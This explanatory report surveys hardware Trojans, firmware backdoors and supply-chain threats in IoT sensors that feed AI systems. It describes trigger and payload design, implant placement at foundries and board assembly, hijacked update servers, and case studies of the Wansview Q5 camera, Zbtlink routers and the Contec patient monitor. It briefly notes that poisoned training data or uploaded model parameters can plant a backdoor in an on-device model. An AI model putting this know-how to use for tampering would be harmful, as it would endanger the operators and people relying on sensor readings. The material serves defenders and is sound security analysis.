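# Hardware backdoors and untrusted firmware in IoT sensors that feed AI systems

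## What is inside an IoT sensor, and why can its operator not see what it does?

An Internet of Things (IoT) sensor is a networked device that measures something physical, such as light, sound, heat or pressure, and sends the readings to other systems. Examples include security cameras, smart speakers, cold-store thermometers and hospital patient monitors. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 14.3 billion connected devices in 2022 and a forecast of 29 billion for 2027.

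Many IoT sensors now feed AI models that recognise faces, flag failing pumps or alert nurses. The people who install these sensors rarely know which chips are inside or what the software does. The circuits or software could therefore hide a function that lets an outsider control the device or falsify the readings a model relies on.

### From light to a decision

*SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern sensor into four parts. The transducer turns light, sound, heat or pressure into an electrical signal. This signal is usually weak and noisy, so an amplifier strengthens it and a filter reduces the noise; together these circuits form the analog front end. An analog-to-digital converter then turns the voltage into numbers. Software on the device starts from these numbers and has no independent record of the voltage or of the physical conditions being measured, such as the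 temperature in the room. If a false signal enters before the converter, every later stage treats it as an ordinary measurement.

A camera's image sensor is a chip with a large array of transducers, photosensitive elements that measure the light coming through the lens. They measure brightness but cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny filters. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of four pixels with one red, one blue and two green. A readout circuit converts the measurements to numbers, and the chip usually does some processing itself, such as correcting defective pixels or cropping the frame. It then sends the image over a data link to an image signal processor, which estimates the missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing) and may also adjust tones, remove noise or compress the result. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues show in *SoK*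 (2024), a survey of camera security in self-driving vehicles, that many of these steps are specific to the manufacturer. They reviewed 42 security papers and found none that explicitly targeted the processing on the image sensor chip itself.

A camera image goes through many calculations before it reaches a model, and a small fault between two of them can have a large effect. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used radio interference from up to 30 centimetres away to disrupt the data link inside eight commercial cameras. On the small computer board they examined most closely, the receiving hardware detected the corrupted rows, discarded them and put the next good row in the gap. Rows of the Bayer pattern alternate between blue-green and green-red, so one missing row shifted every row below it into the wrong colours, and a coloured band appeared across the picture. The hardware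 logged the errors in a status register, but the image signal processor still processed the frame as if it were complete. A single band was enough to make objects vanish, appear or change identity, with success rates of up to 98.5% against object detectors and 80.4% against face detectors.

The image signal processor passes its output to the device's main processor, which runs the firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. In a camera, the firmware configures the image sensor, collects the frames, checks passwords and manages the network connection. A Wi-Fi or cellular module, often a small computer with its own firmware, transmits the data. The data may then pass through a gateway, a local box that gathers traffic from several devices and forwards it, on its way to the vendor's servers, the "cloud". An AI model, there or on the customer's own machines, turns the frame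 into a statement such as "person at the back door".

The model does not always sit at the far end. Stewart, Moss and co-authors sort sensors into five types, largely by where the inference happens, that is, where a model draws its conclusion from the data:

- A traditional sensor has no network connection and no model.
- An IoT sensor, in their narrow sense, mostly passes data to cloud storage.
- An AIoT sensor streams its data to a model in the cloud.
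- An edge AI sensor runs a model on the device or close by, as when a smartwatch shares the computation with a phone.
- A TinyML sensor (the name comes from "tiny machine learning") runs the whole model on its own microcontroller and often transmits only the result.

People commonly call all the networked types IoT sensors. Where the model runs matters to a defender because it determines whether anyone outside the device ever receives the raw data.

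### Hidden on purpose or broken by accident

A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or change its behaviour, which somebody put there on purpose. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip or circuit board.

Trojans and backdoors commonly have a trigger, which is the condition that activates them, and a payload, which is what they then do. In a camera, the trigger might be a particular network message, and the payload might send a copy of the video stream to an outsider. Wang and colleagues point out that the trigger does no harm by itself but helps the attacker avoid detection. They describe an ideal trigger as one that normal operation will almost never produce, such as a random 1,024-bit input. There are more than 10^308 inputs of that length, so nobody will find the right one by chance in a functional test.

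A backdoor differs from a vulnerability in being intentional, and a finished product holds little evidence of intent. In *A 20-Year-Old IoT Vulnerability Is Still Shipping in a 2026 Home Camera*, Pesce (2026) describes what his team at the security firm Finite State found in the Wansview Q5, a cheap indoor camera that people buy to watch babies and pets. The camera ran a small web server with a flaw that had been public since 2002. Any device on the same network could use the flaw to read every file on the camera without a password, including one that held an access token for the manufacturer's cloud, where the live video is stored. This access would be useful to a spy, but Pesce sees no sign of sabotage. He attributes the flaw to a developer who needed a free, lightweight web server, picked one that worked and never revisited the choice. Finite State sells tools for finding such flaws, so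 it has a commercial interest in the story. Pesce's explanation is plausible, but nothing in the code would confirm it or rule it out.

### Why the device is a black box

No single company can give a complete account of a sensor. According to Wang and colleagues, different parties, often in different countries, may handle design, fabrication, packaging, board assembly and maintenance. Even simple devices have many suppliers. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023), by Stewart, Warden and colleagues, includes the parts list of a small camera module that they built at Harvard. The parts cost $14.51 in total and come from eight named suppliers, but the list gives no manufacturer for the resistors, the capacitors or the bare circuit board. Wang and colleagues assume in their study that the attacker can add or swap small, anonymous parts like these.

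The brand name on a sensor may not show who made it, because some sensors are white-label devices, which one company makes and others sell under their own brands. In *Storm on the Horizon*, Mager and Forte traced the Wansview Q5 camera to AJCloud, a company in Nanjing that also provides the firmware, phone apps and cloud service. Wansview, a company in Shenzhen, appeared to them to be mainly a reseller. AJCloud also supplies a number of other brands, whose apps are identical apart from the branding and whose cameras differ only slightly. The trade publication IPVM put the number of devices on the platform at one million or more.

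Cameras from two brands may be the same device, so buying a second brand can give an operator less assurance than it seems to. Brands can also share flaws. Mager and Forte found a weakness in AJCloud's cloud service that let them view and control the cameras of every brand on it. The supply chain can involve still more companies, as when the disclosure of the 2002 flaw revealed another manufacturer, IOTECH (Shenzhen). Pesce confirms a fix only for the Wansview unit that his team tested, and the trade site IT Brief UK noted that this leaves the status of other products on the same platform uncertain.

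Firmware reaches the customer as compiled code, which is machine instructions without the names and comments that make a program readable. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) explains why small devices are harder to inspect than ordinary computers. Their developers usually compile the operating system, network software and application into one file, with few boundaries where an outsider could observe a single part. Raw camera or microphone data sits in memory that the rest of the program can access. To rule out a spying function, an auditor has to check all the software on the device, including any third-party network code.

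Getting that file is a separate problem. Engineers use debug ports on the circuit board to read a device's logs and memory during development. A careful manufacturer locks these ports before sale and turns on secure boot, which makes the chip refuse any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature. These measures keep out both attackers and the owner. The Q5 had neither protection. Mager and Forte were able to read its firmware because they found a working serial port on the board and secure boot switched off, although the chip supported it. A camera with both protections would have been harder to examine.

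A motivated specialist can open and inspect many IoT sensors, but a hospital or shop that runs fifty of them generally has no such specialist. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025) describes how a researcher's weekend project, with AI doing part of the reverse engineering, turned up several vulnerabilities in a popular camera with about 25,000 units exposed directly to the internet.

Monitoring network traffic from outside the device also has limits. Mager and Forte tried to intercept the traffic of both the camera and its phone app but failed, because the connections used sound encryption and certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only one particular security certificate and so rejects an eavesdropper posing as the server. They could read the exchanges between app and cloud only because an old Windows version of the app wrote them, unencrypted, to a log file. They also saw unreadable packets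 going to and from many different addresses, which turned out to be part of the ordinary process phones use to find cameras behind home routers. An operator reading a firewall log might not be able to tell this harmless traffic from a covert leak.

The operator also cannot disconnect the Q5 from the internet, because it does not work without its vendor's cloud. Pesce sensibly advises operators to put the camera on a separate network segment with no inbound access, which stops an intruder elsewhere on the network from reaching it. But the camera's outbound connection to the vendor has to stay open.

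Even after someone has read a device's firmware, an over-the-air update can replace it. These updates arrive through the network, often without any action by the owner. Warden and colleagues warn that updates "may invalidate past audits" and could serve as a route for an attack from inside the company. But Wansview also used an over-the-air update to repair its camera. The company removed the faulty web server and sent out new firmware, which installed itself whenever a camera was online. An operator who had blocked updates to preserve an earlier clean result would have kept the 2002 flaw. Whoever controls the update channel can fix or subvert every camera without giving the owner a say.

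### Sensors that report only a conclusion

The operator of a cloud camera can at least compare its footage with its alerts, but a TinyML sensor provides no footage to compare. The Harvard module, for example, captures a greyscale image of 320 by 320 pixels, shrinks it to 96 by 96, runs it through a small neural network and sends out a single byte, a number from 0 to 255 that expresses the model's confidence that a person is present. The module does not transmit the image or keep it in storage.

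This is good for privacy, and Stewart, Moss and co-authors say such sensors have a much smaller attack surface when they have no network connection. They also think TinyML sensors may be more opaque than most others. Developers rarely put explainable models on such small chips, and the compression that makes a model fit can make it even harder to see how the model works.

The model's errors make a backdoor harder to detect. In its final compressed form, the Harvard model classified 75.5% of test images correctly. It reported a person in 23.9% of the empty scenes and missed 25.1% of the people. If a backdoor suppressed the signal for one particular visitor, the result would look like an ordinary miss, and the operator would have no image to check it against. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explores ways to let a remote party validate such a result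 without access to the input.

### Machine learning sensors

Warden and colleagues propose keeping the unit sealed but making it simple enough to audit. Their "machine learning sensor" is a self-contained part with its own small processor, which runs a model on the device and reports the result to the rest of the system through a very simple interface. Their example is a person detector with three pins. Two supply power and ground, and the third carries a voltage while someone is in view. The product's main processor cannot access the images, so an auditor checking whether the product can record people can examine one small component instead of all the software.

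Two of their design rules go against normal industry practice. The module should have no networking, because any connection widens the attack surface. Nobody should be able to update its software after deployment, since a privacy guarantee means little if the module's behaviour can change. They suggest building the module around a common microcontroller with no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular radio, so that a third party can verify fairly easily that it cannot go online. Even then, they add, high confidence may require inspecting the source code.

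They acknowledge the drawbacks. A separate processor costs money in a market where a few cents decide a design, and it will use more power at first. A model that nobody can update also loses accuracy as real-world conditions move away from its training data. Preventing updates would also have left a flaw like the Wansview one in place for the life of the product, though with no network connection far fewer people could have reached it.

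The proposal protects against leaks but does much less against false readings, which are the greater worry when an AI system acts on the output. Three pins limit what a tampered module can send out, but a Trojan ahead of the model could still hold the signal pin low while a burglar walks past. Warden and colleagues also make an exception to their own rule, in that they would allow someone to upload new model parameters to adapt a sensor to a new task, such as detecting rodents on a farm. They consider the risk manageable because no executable code changes. However, parameters determine what the model answers, and someone can write a backdoor into them that changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen pattern is in the input. Warden and colleagues do acknowledge one risk of this kind, that a careless or malicious manufacturer could exploit the trust in on-device processing to sell a module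 whose microphone is not really separate from the main processor.

### What a datasheet tells a buyer

Electronic parts come with a datasheet that lists specifications such as voltages, operating temperatures and dimensions. In a 2023 paper, Stewart and colleagues extend the datasheet to sensors that contain a machine-learning model. Their template keeps the usual hardware data and adds a security and privacy label, a description of the training data and the model, the environmental footprint, and measurements of how the whole device performs under realistic conditions. They filled it in for their own module and for a commercial one, the Person Sensor from Useful Sensors.

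A buyer learns useful things from these sheets. The Harvard module's performance drops sharply when people stand three to five metres away, and its confidence is about 20% lower for people with darker skin. For the commercial sensor both effects are around 10%. No ordinary datasheet would reveal that, and a buyer could repeat the measurements. On hidden functions the commercial sensor's label is much thinner:

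| Item on the label | Entry for the commercial sensor | What the buyer still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Camera images, continuously; none stored or shared | Whether the unit in hand behaves this way |
| Place of manufacture | China | Which firms made and assembled the parts |
| Firmware version | Not disclosed | Which program is installed |
| Security updates | None; the firmware cannot be changed | What happens if someone finds a flaw |
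| Ports and protocols | Not disclosed | Whether there is another way in |
| Hardware and software safety | Not disclosed | Which protections exist, if any |
| List of software and hardware components | Not disclosed | Whether a part has a known vulnerability |

Companies withhold some information for commercial reasons. Stewart, Warden and co-authors had to obscure the company's training data and model details to win its cooperation, and they expect balancing openness with trade secrets to remain a problem. They also point to a deeper limitation: a datasheet depends on its writer's accuracy and honesty, and can fall out of date after an update.

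Sensor documentation can be inaccurate even when nobody intends to deceive. The paper describes a test of the Harvard module with 39 people at distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres. The module's datasheet, in the appendix, describes what appears to be the same test with 40 people at 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 metres. The paper gives the module's dimensions as roughly 27 by 28 millimetres, while the datasheet gives 10 by 10. These are mistakes in a careful academic project that aimed to be transparent, and readers can catch them only because both versions are public.

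The paper suggests certification by a trusted third party. When the paper was written, no certification body or standard existed specifically for machine learning sensors. The commercial sensor has one outside check, an audit by the firm Kudelski Security. But because the firmware version is withheld, a buyer cannot tell whether the sensor runs the same firmware that the auditors examined.

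## Who could plant a backdoor in a sensor, when, and to what end?

An audit covers a sensor only in the state the auditors examined. The buyer also depends on everyone who handled the chip, board or firmware before delivery, and on everyone who can send the device new software afterwards. According to Schneier on Security's *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (2019), any one of thousands of people, acting alone, could add a backdoor to a finished product.

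No single test guards against every kind of backdoor, so security engineers start with a threat model. It describes who the adversary is, at what stage they have access, what activates the hidden function, and what the function then does. These details determine which checks are worth paying for. For instance, an operator can't find an extra component in the amplifier by reading the firmware.

Many things can activate a backdoor. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on protecting chip layouts, lists a specific input, a particular sequence of operations, and a date or time. A networked sensor can also wait for a message from a server, and Wang and colleagues built Trojans that respond to sound, light or radio waves aimed at the sensor. A date trigger works without any contact with the device after sale, but the attacker cannot easily change the date. With a network message, the attacker can choose the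 moment, but somebody might record the traffic.

Some hidden functions need no trigger. In *hardware implants* (2018), Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, shows two logic chips that look identical. One is genuine, and the other is a tiny computer that performs the same logic and also stores the last 1,024 bits it handled.

### From the design office to the update server

An engineer on the design team can put a Trojan in any part of the circuit, according to *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023). Outside contractors can have the same reach. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) gives the example of vendors who add test circuitry to a chip and so have access to its whole design. A change made at the design stage reaches every unit of that sensor model. Colleagues might notice it in a design review or during calibration.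 Comparison with a golden reference, a design known to be clean, could also expose it, but Wang and colleagues point out that this fails if the same party controls both the change and the reference.

Chip designers also buy ready-made circuit blocks, and one chip can contain the work of tens or hundreds of vendors, according to *The Secret Life of Supply Chains*, a talk on hardware attacks (d'Antoine, 2022). A dishonest vendor could add a function that is missing from the specification and test it carefully to make sure it activates only under rare conditions. Every chip with that block would carry the function, regardless of the device's brand. The chip designer is best placed to notice, but may know only the block's inputs and outputs. Even if the designer found the function, it might be unclear whether it was a backdoor, since *Design for Assurance* (2023) draws no strict line between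 a Trojan and a design flaw that is hard to find.

The finished layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips. Few designers own one; *HW2VEC* (2021) puts the cost of a new foundry at $5 billion in 2015. The attacker in *SCARF* (2024) is a rogue foundry engineer with professional design software who can add, substitute or remove circuitry. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes a more constrained attacker, who would probably put a Trojan in an empty area of the layout. Moving existing circuits to make room could upset the chip's timing or delay an order that usually takes three months, and either could reveal the Trojan.

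A change to the masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon, reaches every chip made with them. Natural variation between chips can hide a small Trojan from electrical tests, but the designer could compare the chip with the original layout file. D'Antoine thinks only detailed microscopy of the opened chip would be likely to reveal one proof of concept from the University of Michigan.

Someone could add a second chip beside the first at the packaging plant, where bare chips are enclosed in their housings. FitzPatrick writes that a customer in Shenzhen can hand over a box of bare chips and get them back packaged the next day. The hardware designer Andrew Huang, cited by d'Antoine, estimates that an implant joined with fine wires inside the package would cost tens of thousands of dollars at the low end, and one in a package as small as the chip itself would cost several hundred thousand. The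 implant would affect a batch. The manufacturer might find it by X-raying the part from the side, although many legitimate parts also contain two chips.

Workers who assemble the circuit board can swap a component, add one or change the copper tracks across a batch. Hudson showed in *Modchips of the State* that a hobbyist can make such a change too, using a small implant on a server board. The chief executive of the server maker Supermicro has argued that a single contractor's change would not match the rest of the design. That protection works only if someone has the complete design and checks boards against it, which the reseller of a white-label camera may be unable to do.

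The next opportunity is the firmware build, when a company compiles its own code and other firms' libraries into one file. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* (2026) describes a backdoor named Keenadu that probably entered Android tablets from several brands at this stage. Somebody had placed a malicious library among the source files and disguised it as a component from the chip maker MediaTek, which has no such component. The firmware had valid digital signatures. An attacker who broke into the update server would not normally have the signing keys, so Kaspersky's analysts concluded that the library was added before signing, and that the brands may not have known.

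Owners noticed problems before the brands explained anything. Users of Alldocube tablets complained of suspicious network lookups. The firmware that the company released after admitting to malware was still infected, though it has since issued clean versions. SecurityWeek reported about 13,000 detections, which includes only devices on which Kaspersky's products found the malware. A short laboratory test would have missed part of the behaviour, because the attackers' server sent no further code until two and a half months after the backdoor first ran.

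An attacker who tampers with a device during shipping can target a single customer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this to Cisco routers meant for Syria's telephone company, according to Schneier on Security. A reviewer who buys the same model in a shop would get a clean one, so only the recipient could notice the tampering. In bunnie studios' *Supply Chain Security Talk* (2019), Huang compares a thorough factory inspection followed by ordinary courier delivery to carefully checking a program and then sending it unencrypted over the internet.

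Technicians who repair or calibrate sensors have the same physical access, usually to one device at a time. By then the sensor has passed its factory tests, and Wang and colleagues expect routine testing after a service to miss a Trojan that doesn't affect normal readings. Spare parts are another weakness. d'Antoine considers cheap counterfeit or recycled parts the most likely supply-chain problem, though the usual motive is profit.

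An update can reach every connected unit. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025) quotes an anonymous source who said that in April 2025 an outsider broke into the update server of the router maker Totolink and made it deliver a malicious script. The script added the routers to Aisuru, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator), which soon passed 100,000 devices. XLab, a security research group, could not verify the people involved, but its own records fitted the account. For example, a web domain that the attackers registered on 25 April was among the world's 700,000 most active within a month. Totolink has fixed the vulnerability, but the botnet stayed at about 300,000 devices.

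Some owners install customised firmware by hand, often from community forums, so a backdoor in one of those files reaches only the people who choose it. Update files also help attackers to study a device. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) assumes that a skilled adversary can extract the update-checking code and any secret keys embedded in it. If a maker uses one such key to approve updates for a whole product line, an attacker could forge them after dismantling a single device.

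### What each adversary can do

A state can reach almost every stage. It can order a company in its jurisdiction to cooperate, place an agent inside a foreign one, or intercept the goods. The NCSC (2020), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, gives telecoms operators separate advice on equipment from "high risk vendors". The main constraint on a state is the consequences of getting caught. Tony Sager, a former NSA official, told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that a country that dominates a technology could in theory plant something in it, but that this attacker "has a risk model, too". If someone finds a backdoor in one unit, customers may stop buying the whole product line.

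A dishonest maker can plant a backdoor without breaking in, because it writes and signs the firmware and runs the servers. A careless maker gives strangers similar opportunities, as Wansview did by selling a camera with a flawed web server. d'Antoine therefore advises assessing a supplier's ordinary security practice first, because attackers don't need a backdoor where that practice is poor. The talk quotes a British report on Huawei that attributed flaws to poor basic engineering competence and security hygiene, and warned that a range of actors could exploit them. A maker can also plant a "bugdoor", a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. Defenders can seek its removal without deciding whether it was deliberate.

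Criminals in the supply chain usually want to compromise many devices and earn a steady income. The operators of the Keenadu tablet backdoor hijacked web searches, collected money for app installations and clicked on advertisements. They could have done more, because the backdoor gave them almost complete control of each tablet. In some firmware, they had built it into the facial recognition service.

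An outsider who breaks into the update server has less power than an insider at the build, provided that devices refuse any file without the maker's signature. Totolink's routers, however, evidently ran a script that the company had never approved. Most botnet operators don't break into update servers at all. The Aisuru botnet consists mostly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders with outdated firmware or factory-default settings, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

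### Spying, disabling, falsifying, and entering the network

Spying on a cloud camera rarely requires a Trojan. The Wansview Q5 stores its live video on the manufacturer's cloud, where a dishonest employee could copy it or a government could demand it. A Trojan becomes useful when the sensor is not supposed to transmit its raw data, but the Trojan then needs a way to get the data out.

One bad update is enough to disable a connected device. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Norwegian bus operator Ruter concluded that the manufacturer Yutong could stop its electric buses this way, and that Yutong calls this technically impossible. To disable a sensor with no network connection, an attacker would need a Trojan triggered by a date or a physical signal.

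A maker can falsify readings by altering the firmware or by editing the numbers on its servers. An analyst could in principle find the altered firmware, but edits on the servers leave no trace on the device. A Trojan in the analog front end could falsify readings even if the firmware is clean. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how false readings can cause a model that predicts machine failures to make the wrong forecast, and how false training data can weaken a model or plant a backdoor in it.

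An attacker who wants to enter the network through the sensor needs a processor and a connection, so a Trojan confined to the amplifier would not work. Firmware is the natural place for this backdoor. *Software Unclonable Functions for IoT Devices Identification and Security* (2025) cites a demonstration in which malicious firmware in a smart plug opened a channel back to the attacker's computer. The maker could also use its own update access, since the device already sits behind the customer's firewall. Putting the sensor on a separate network segment limits this attack but does not stop the maker from pursuing the other three aims.

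### Would a capable state bother with hardware?

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards. FitzPatrick thought the attack feasible but an odd choice, because modified firmware could do most of what the article described just as stealthily, at far lower cost and without leaving a physical object behind. He argued that installing malicious software on 10,000 machines is a system management task, whereas installing malicious hardware on them "starts out as an HR problem". And if ten million altered boards all contacted the same server, everyone would notice. Firmware is also easier to deny, because a flaw in code can pass for a mistake, while an extra chip is harder to explain.

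The record of discoveries supports this view. River Loop Security (2018) knew of nobody who had verified the Bloomberg claims, and the US director of national intelligence said he had seen no evidence for them. DSHR's Blog (2018) judged the reports probably wrong, though it noted that experts agreed such implants are feasible. FitzPatrick writes in *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that card skimmers and keystroke loggers turn up all the time, but that nobody had seen a deployed hardware backdoor in a server. This lack of sightings is weaker evidence about cheap sensors, because far fewer specialists open them.

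The main reason to plant a backdoor in hardware rather than software is that it is more likely to persist. An owner can check a program's cryptographic fingerprint before running it, and the maker can replace a bad program. Huang points out that hardware has no such fingerprint, because taking one would mean inspecting every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy the device. Engineers usually cannot patch flaws they discover in a chip after fabrication, according to *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024). An intelligence service could easily afford a hardware backdoor at Huang's lower cost estimate. A hardware backdoor can sometimes be as easy to deny as a software one, because an altered circuit block can pass for a design error, although an added chip cannot.

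FitzPatrick's point about ten million boards also assumes that the implant must report to someone. A Trojan that falsifies a reading when it receives a physical signal never sends a message, and only the devices near the attacker misbehave. Hardware backdoors therefore suit sensors better than servers, at least when the attacker wants to produce false data.

A state that controls the maker of an ordinary cloud camera would still gain little from altering its circuits, because update and cloud access already serve all four aims. A hardware backdoor becomes worth the effort when the sensor is offline, takes no updates, or belongs to an operator who checks every firmware file. Better firmware checking may therefore push the most capable attackers towards hardware, but it would still be of some use, since d'Antoine expects most implants to work by opening a way in for malicious software.

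Nine threat models cover most of these combinations:

| Threat model | Adversary and access | Likely activation | Units affected | Aims it suits | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's access | Maker, or a state that compels it, through normal update and cloud channels | Maker's command | One, some or all connected units | All four | Almost nobody; the traffic looks ordinary |
| Careless maker | Any outsider who finds an unintended flaw | Network message | Every reachable unit with the flaw | All four | Researchers who examine the firmware |
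| Poisoned build | Criminal or state agent who adds code before signing | Delay, date or server message | Whole product lines, sometimes several brands | All four | The brand's developers; firmware analysts |
| Hijacked updates | Outsider on the maker's update server | Installation of the update | Units that update during the break-in | All four | The maker; devices that check signatures refuse the file |
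| Design insider | Engineer or contractor who alters the circuit | Rare input, date or physical signal | Every unit of the model | Disabling, falsifying | Design reviewers; holders of an independent reference |
| Bought-in block | Vendor of a circuit block | Rare input or sequence | Every chip with the block, across brands | Spying, disabling, entering the network | The chip's designer |
| Rogue foundry | Engineer at the chip factory | Rare input, date or physical signal | Every chip from the altered masks | Disabling, falsifying, spying | A designer with the layout file and a microscope |
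| Board implant | Worker in packaging or board assembly | Physical signal, or none | A batch | Falsifying, disabling, opening a way in for software | A manufacturer that checks boards against the full design |
| Intercepted device | State or criminal with access during shipping or repair | Any | One customer, or one unit | All four | The recipient, by comparison with a clean unit |

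## What hidden functions have been found in shipped devices?

Researchers and public agencies have found that firmware in some routers, patient monitors and cameras can be used to control the device in ways the makers had not clearly disclosed. The investigators mostly agree on what the code can do, but not on why it is there. Whether a device belongs under "maker's access", "careless maker" or "poisoned build" depends on that reason. A Norwegian test of electric buses raised a related worry about a function that the maker had never hidden.

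### Zbtlink routers

Many sensors reach the internet through another company's router, and whoever controls the router can block their readings, delay them or send them elsewhere. Zbtlink is a brand of Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics, a Chinese company that also makes white-label routers. Some of its models connect through the mobile network, so they suit remote places such as oil pipelines and roadside billboards.

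Jacob Baines, chief technology officer of the security firm VulnCheck, bought a Zbtlink router through Alibaba and ran it on an isolated network. In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* (August 2026), he describes two suspicious entries in the router's list of running programs. Both were named "kworker", the name Linux uses for its kernel's background tasks. Linux lists the genuine tasks in square brackets, but these two had none. They were ordinary programs running as root, the account with unlimited rights.

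Baines identified the program as a modified copy of a small remote-control tool posted on GitHub in 2015. It tries to contact an outside server about every 35 seconds and runs any command it receives. It does not verify the server's identity or encrypt the exchange. Baines set up his own server in place of the real one and had full control of the router about two seconds later. A firewall gives little protection because the router opens the connection from the inside.

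VulnCheck then examined the firmware on Zbtlink's download page and confirmed the same program in 21 images for 20 models. The images' version numbers look like dates and run from September 2020 to 2025. VulnCheck's advisory, *ENDLESSDOORS*, classifies the program as "Embedded Malicious Code" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits commercially from dramatic findings, but it also published the files' cryptographic fingerprints, which lets others check the result.

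Security researchers usually warn a maker privately before they publish, so that it has time to prepare a fix, but Baines chose not to. He argued that the custom is meant for unintended flaws, whereas Zbtlink's own startup script launched this program, and that a warning would mainly have helped whoever ran the servers.

Zbtlink gave more than one explanation. AJ Vicens reported for Reuters on 6 August that the company was suspending sales of the affected routers, withdrawing the firmware and developing updates. The company described the program as "solely" an after-sales support tool, used only at a customer's request, and said nobody had ever used it for unauthorised access. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* quotes a different statement, in which the company said the tool generally stays on sample units and does not ship in mass production. That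 is hard to reconcile with 21 images on a public download page, although the factory may install other versions. In a notice on the same page, Zbtlink referred to "firmware security vulnerabilities", which would make the program a mistake.

Baines objected to Zbtlink's explanation that the program was a support tool. He found no way for a customer to request or authorise access, and the company had not explained why a support tool had a name that hid it among system tasks. Zbtlink also cannot rule out that someone misused the program, because anyone on the network path could have taken control without involving the company's servers.

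Baines then bought an $88 router on Amazon from Deep Orange, a small New York company that sells a Zhibotong model under its own name. In *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, he reports that the router's 2019 firmware lacked the first program but contained two others. One listens for commands from the internet, and the router's default firewall rules let them through. That program's only protections are a checksum that anyone can forge and an address check with a built-in bypass. VulnCheck scanned the internet for four days in August 2026 and got answers from 203 devices in 22 countries, covering 16 models.

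The other program contacts a server and waits for instructions. Its operator can run commands, read the owner's login for the internet provider, and redirect the network's web traffic to servers the operator chooses. Its code also contains a backup server name, split into fragments so a simple text search would miss it. Nobody owned that name, so VulnCheck registered it and recorded which routers connected to it. By 21 August, 392 routers had connected, 390 of them in China. Of the 392, 363 were the same model, and 83% were on the carrier China Mobile's network.

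Baines calls this "domestic Chinese surveillance technology". The figures would fit about equally well if carriers used the program to manage their customers' routers. Carriers often supply those routers and manage them remotely, and VulnCheck's detection rule for the program includes the label "cmcc_server", which probably refers to China Mobile. But a carrier would have little reason to disguise a server name, or to collect logins that it had issued itself.

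On 9 August 2026, the broadcaster DW reported in *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* that there was no public evidence of anyone using the function against customers. Experts disagreed over whether it was intentional, a maintenance feature left in by accident, or the work of an outsider in the supply chain. Baines's later findings make an outsider less likely. The main server for one of the 2019 programs uses Zhibotong's own domain, at an address that also appears in the newer firmware. An outsider who tampered with one build is unlikely to have had use of the company's servers across two generations of product. The programs may still have come from a contractor, since a key inside one of them appears to refer to MoreQuick, the Chinese company that developed the 2019 firmware.

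Baines advises owners to replace the routers, or at least to tightly restrict their outgoing connections and treat everything behind them as untrusted. Canada's government also issued an advisory. Owners should search their inventories by model number, because the logo may belong to a reseller. Not all relabelled hardware is affected. The Canadian brand MOFI writes its own firmware for a Zhibotong router, and Baines found none of the programs in the version he examined.

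### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) examined it after an outside researcher reported a vulnerability and odd network traffic. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that CISA found in all three firmware versions it tested. The function switches on the monitor's network connection, opens a shared folder at a fixed internet address and copies the folder's contents over the monitor's own programs. Whoever controls that address could therefore take over the monitor. The address belongs to a university with no evident connection to the device.

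CISA judged it very unlikely that this function was a crude way to install updates. It does not check that the new files are genuine, record which files it replaces or keep track of versions, so a hospital could not tell what software its monitor was running. Makers also normally refer to an update server by domain name, but this function uses a numerical address. CISA suggested that a numerical address would give a backdoor's owner some deniability, because a domain name leaves a registration record.

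CISA also built a simulated network, created a fake patient and attached sensors to the monitor. As soon as the monitor started, it began sending the patient's details and readings to the same fixed address. On the real internet, the agency saw the monitor try to connect to the university but saw no reply.

Contec sent the agency two attempted fixes in late 2024. The second removed a line that turned on the network connection at startup, but this had no effect on the suspect function, which turns the connection on by itself. Contec did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*.

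The security firm Claroty reached a different conclusion from much the same code. Its researchers bought a monitor, removed the memory chip and read the firmware. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, they point out that Contec prints the address in its manual and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring station, the computer that collects readings from many bedsides. Resellers of relabelled monitors give the same instruction. If a hospital follows it and routes the traffic correctly, the readings and updates stay inside the building.

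Claroty concluded that Contec had most likely made a serious design error. Contec chose an address outside the ranges reserved for private networks, so the public internet can route traffic sent there to somebody else. If a hospital skips the setup step, its monitors try to reach their station at an address belonging to a Chinese university. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting, and found no server offering update files at the address. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-0626* (2025), likewise describes the trigger as a user's attempt to update the monitor from its menu.

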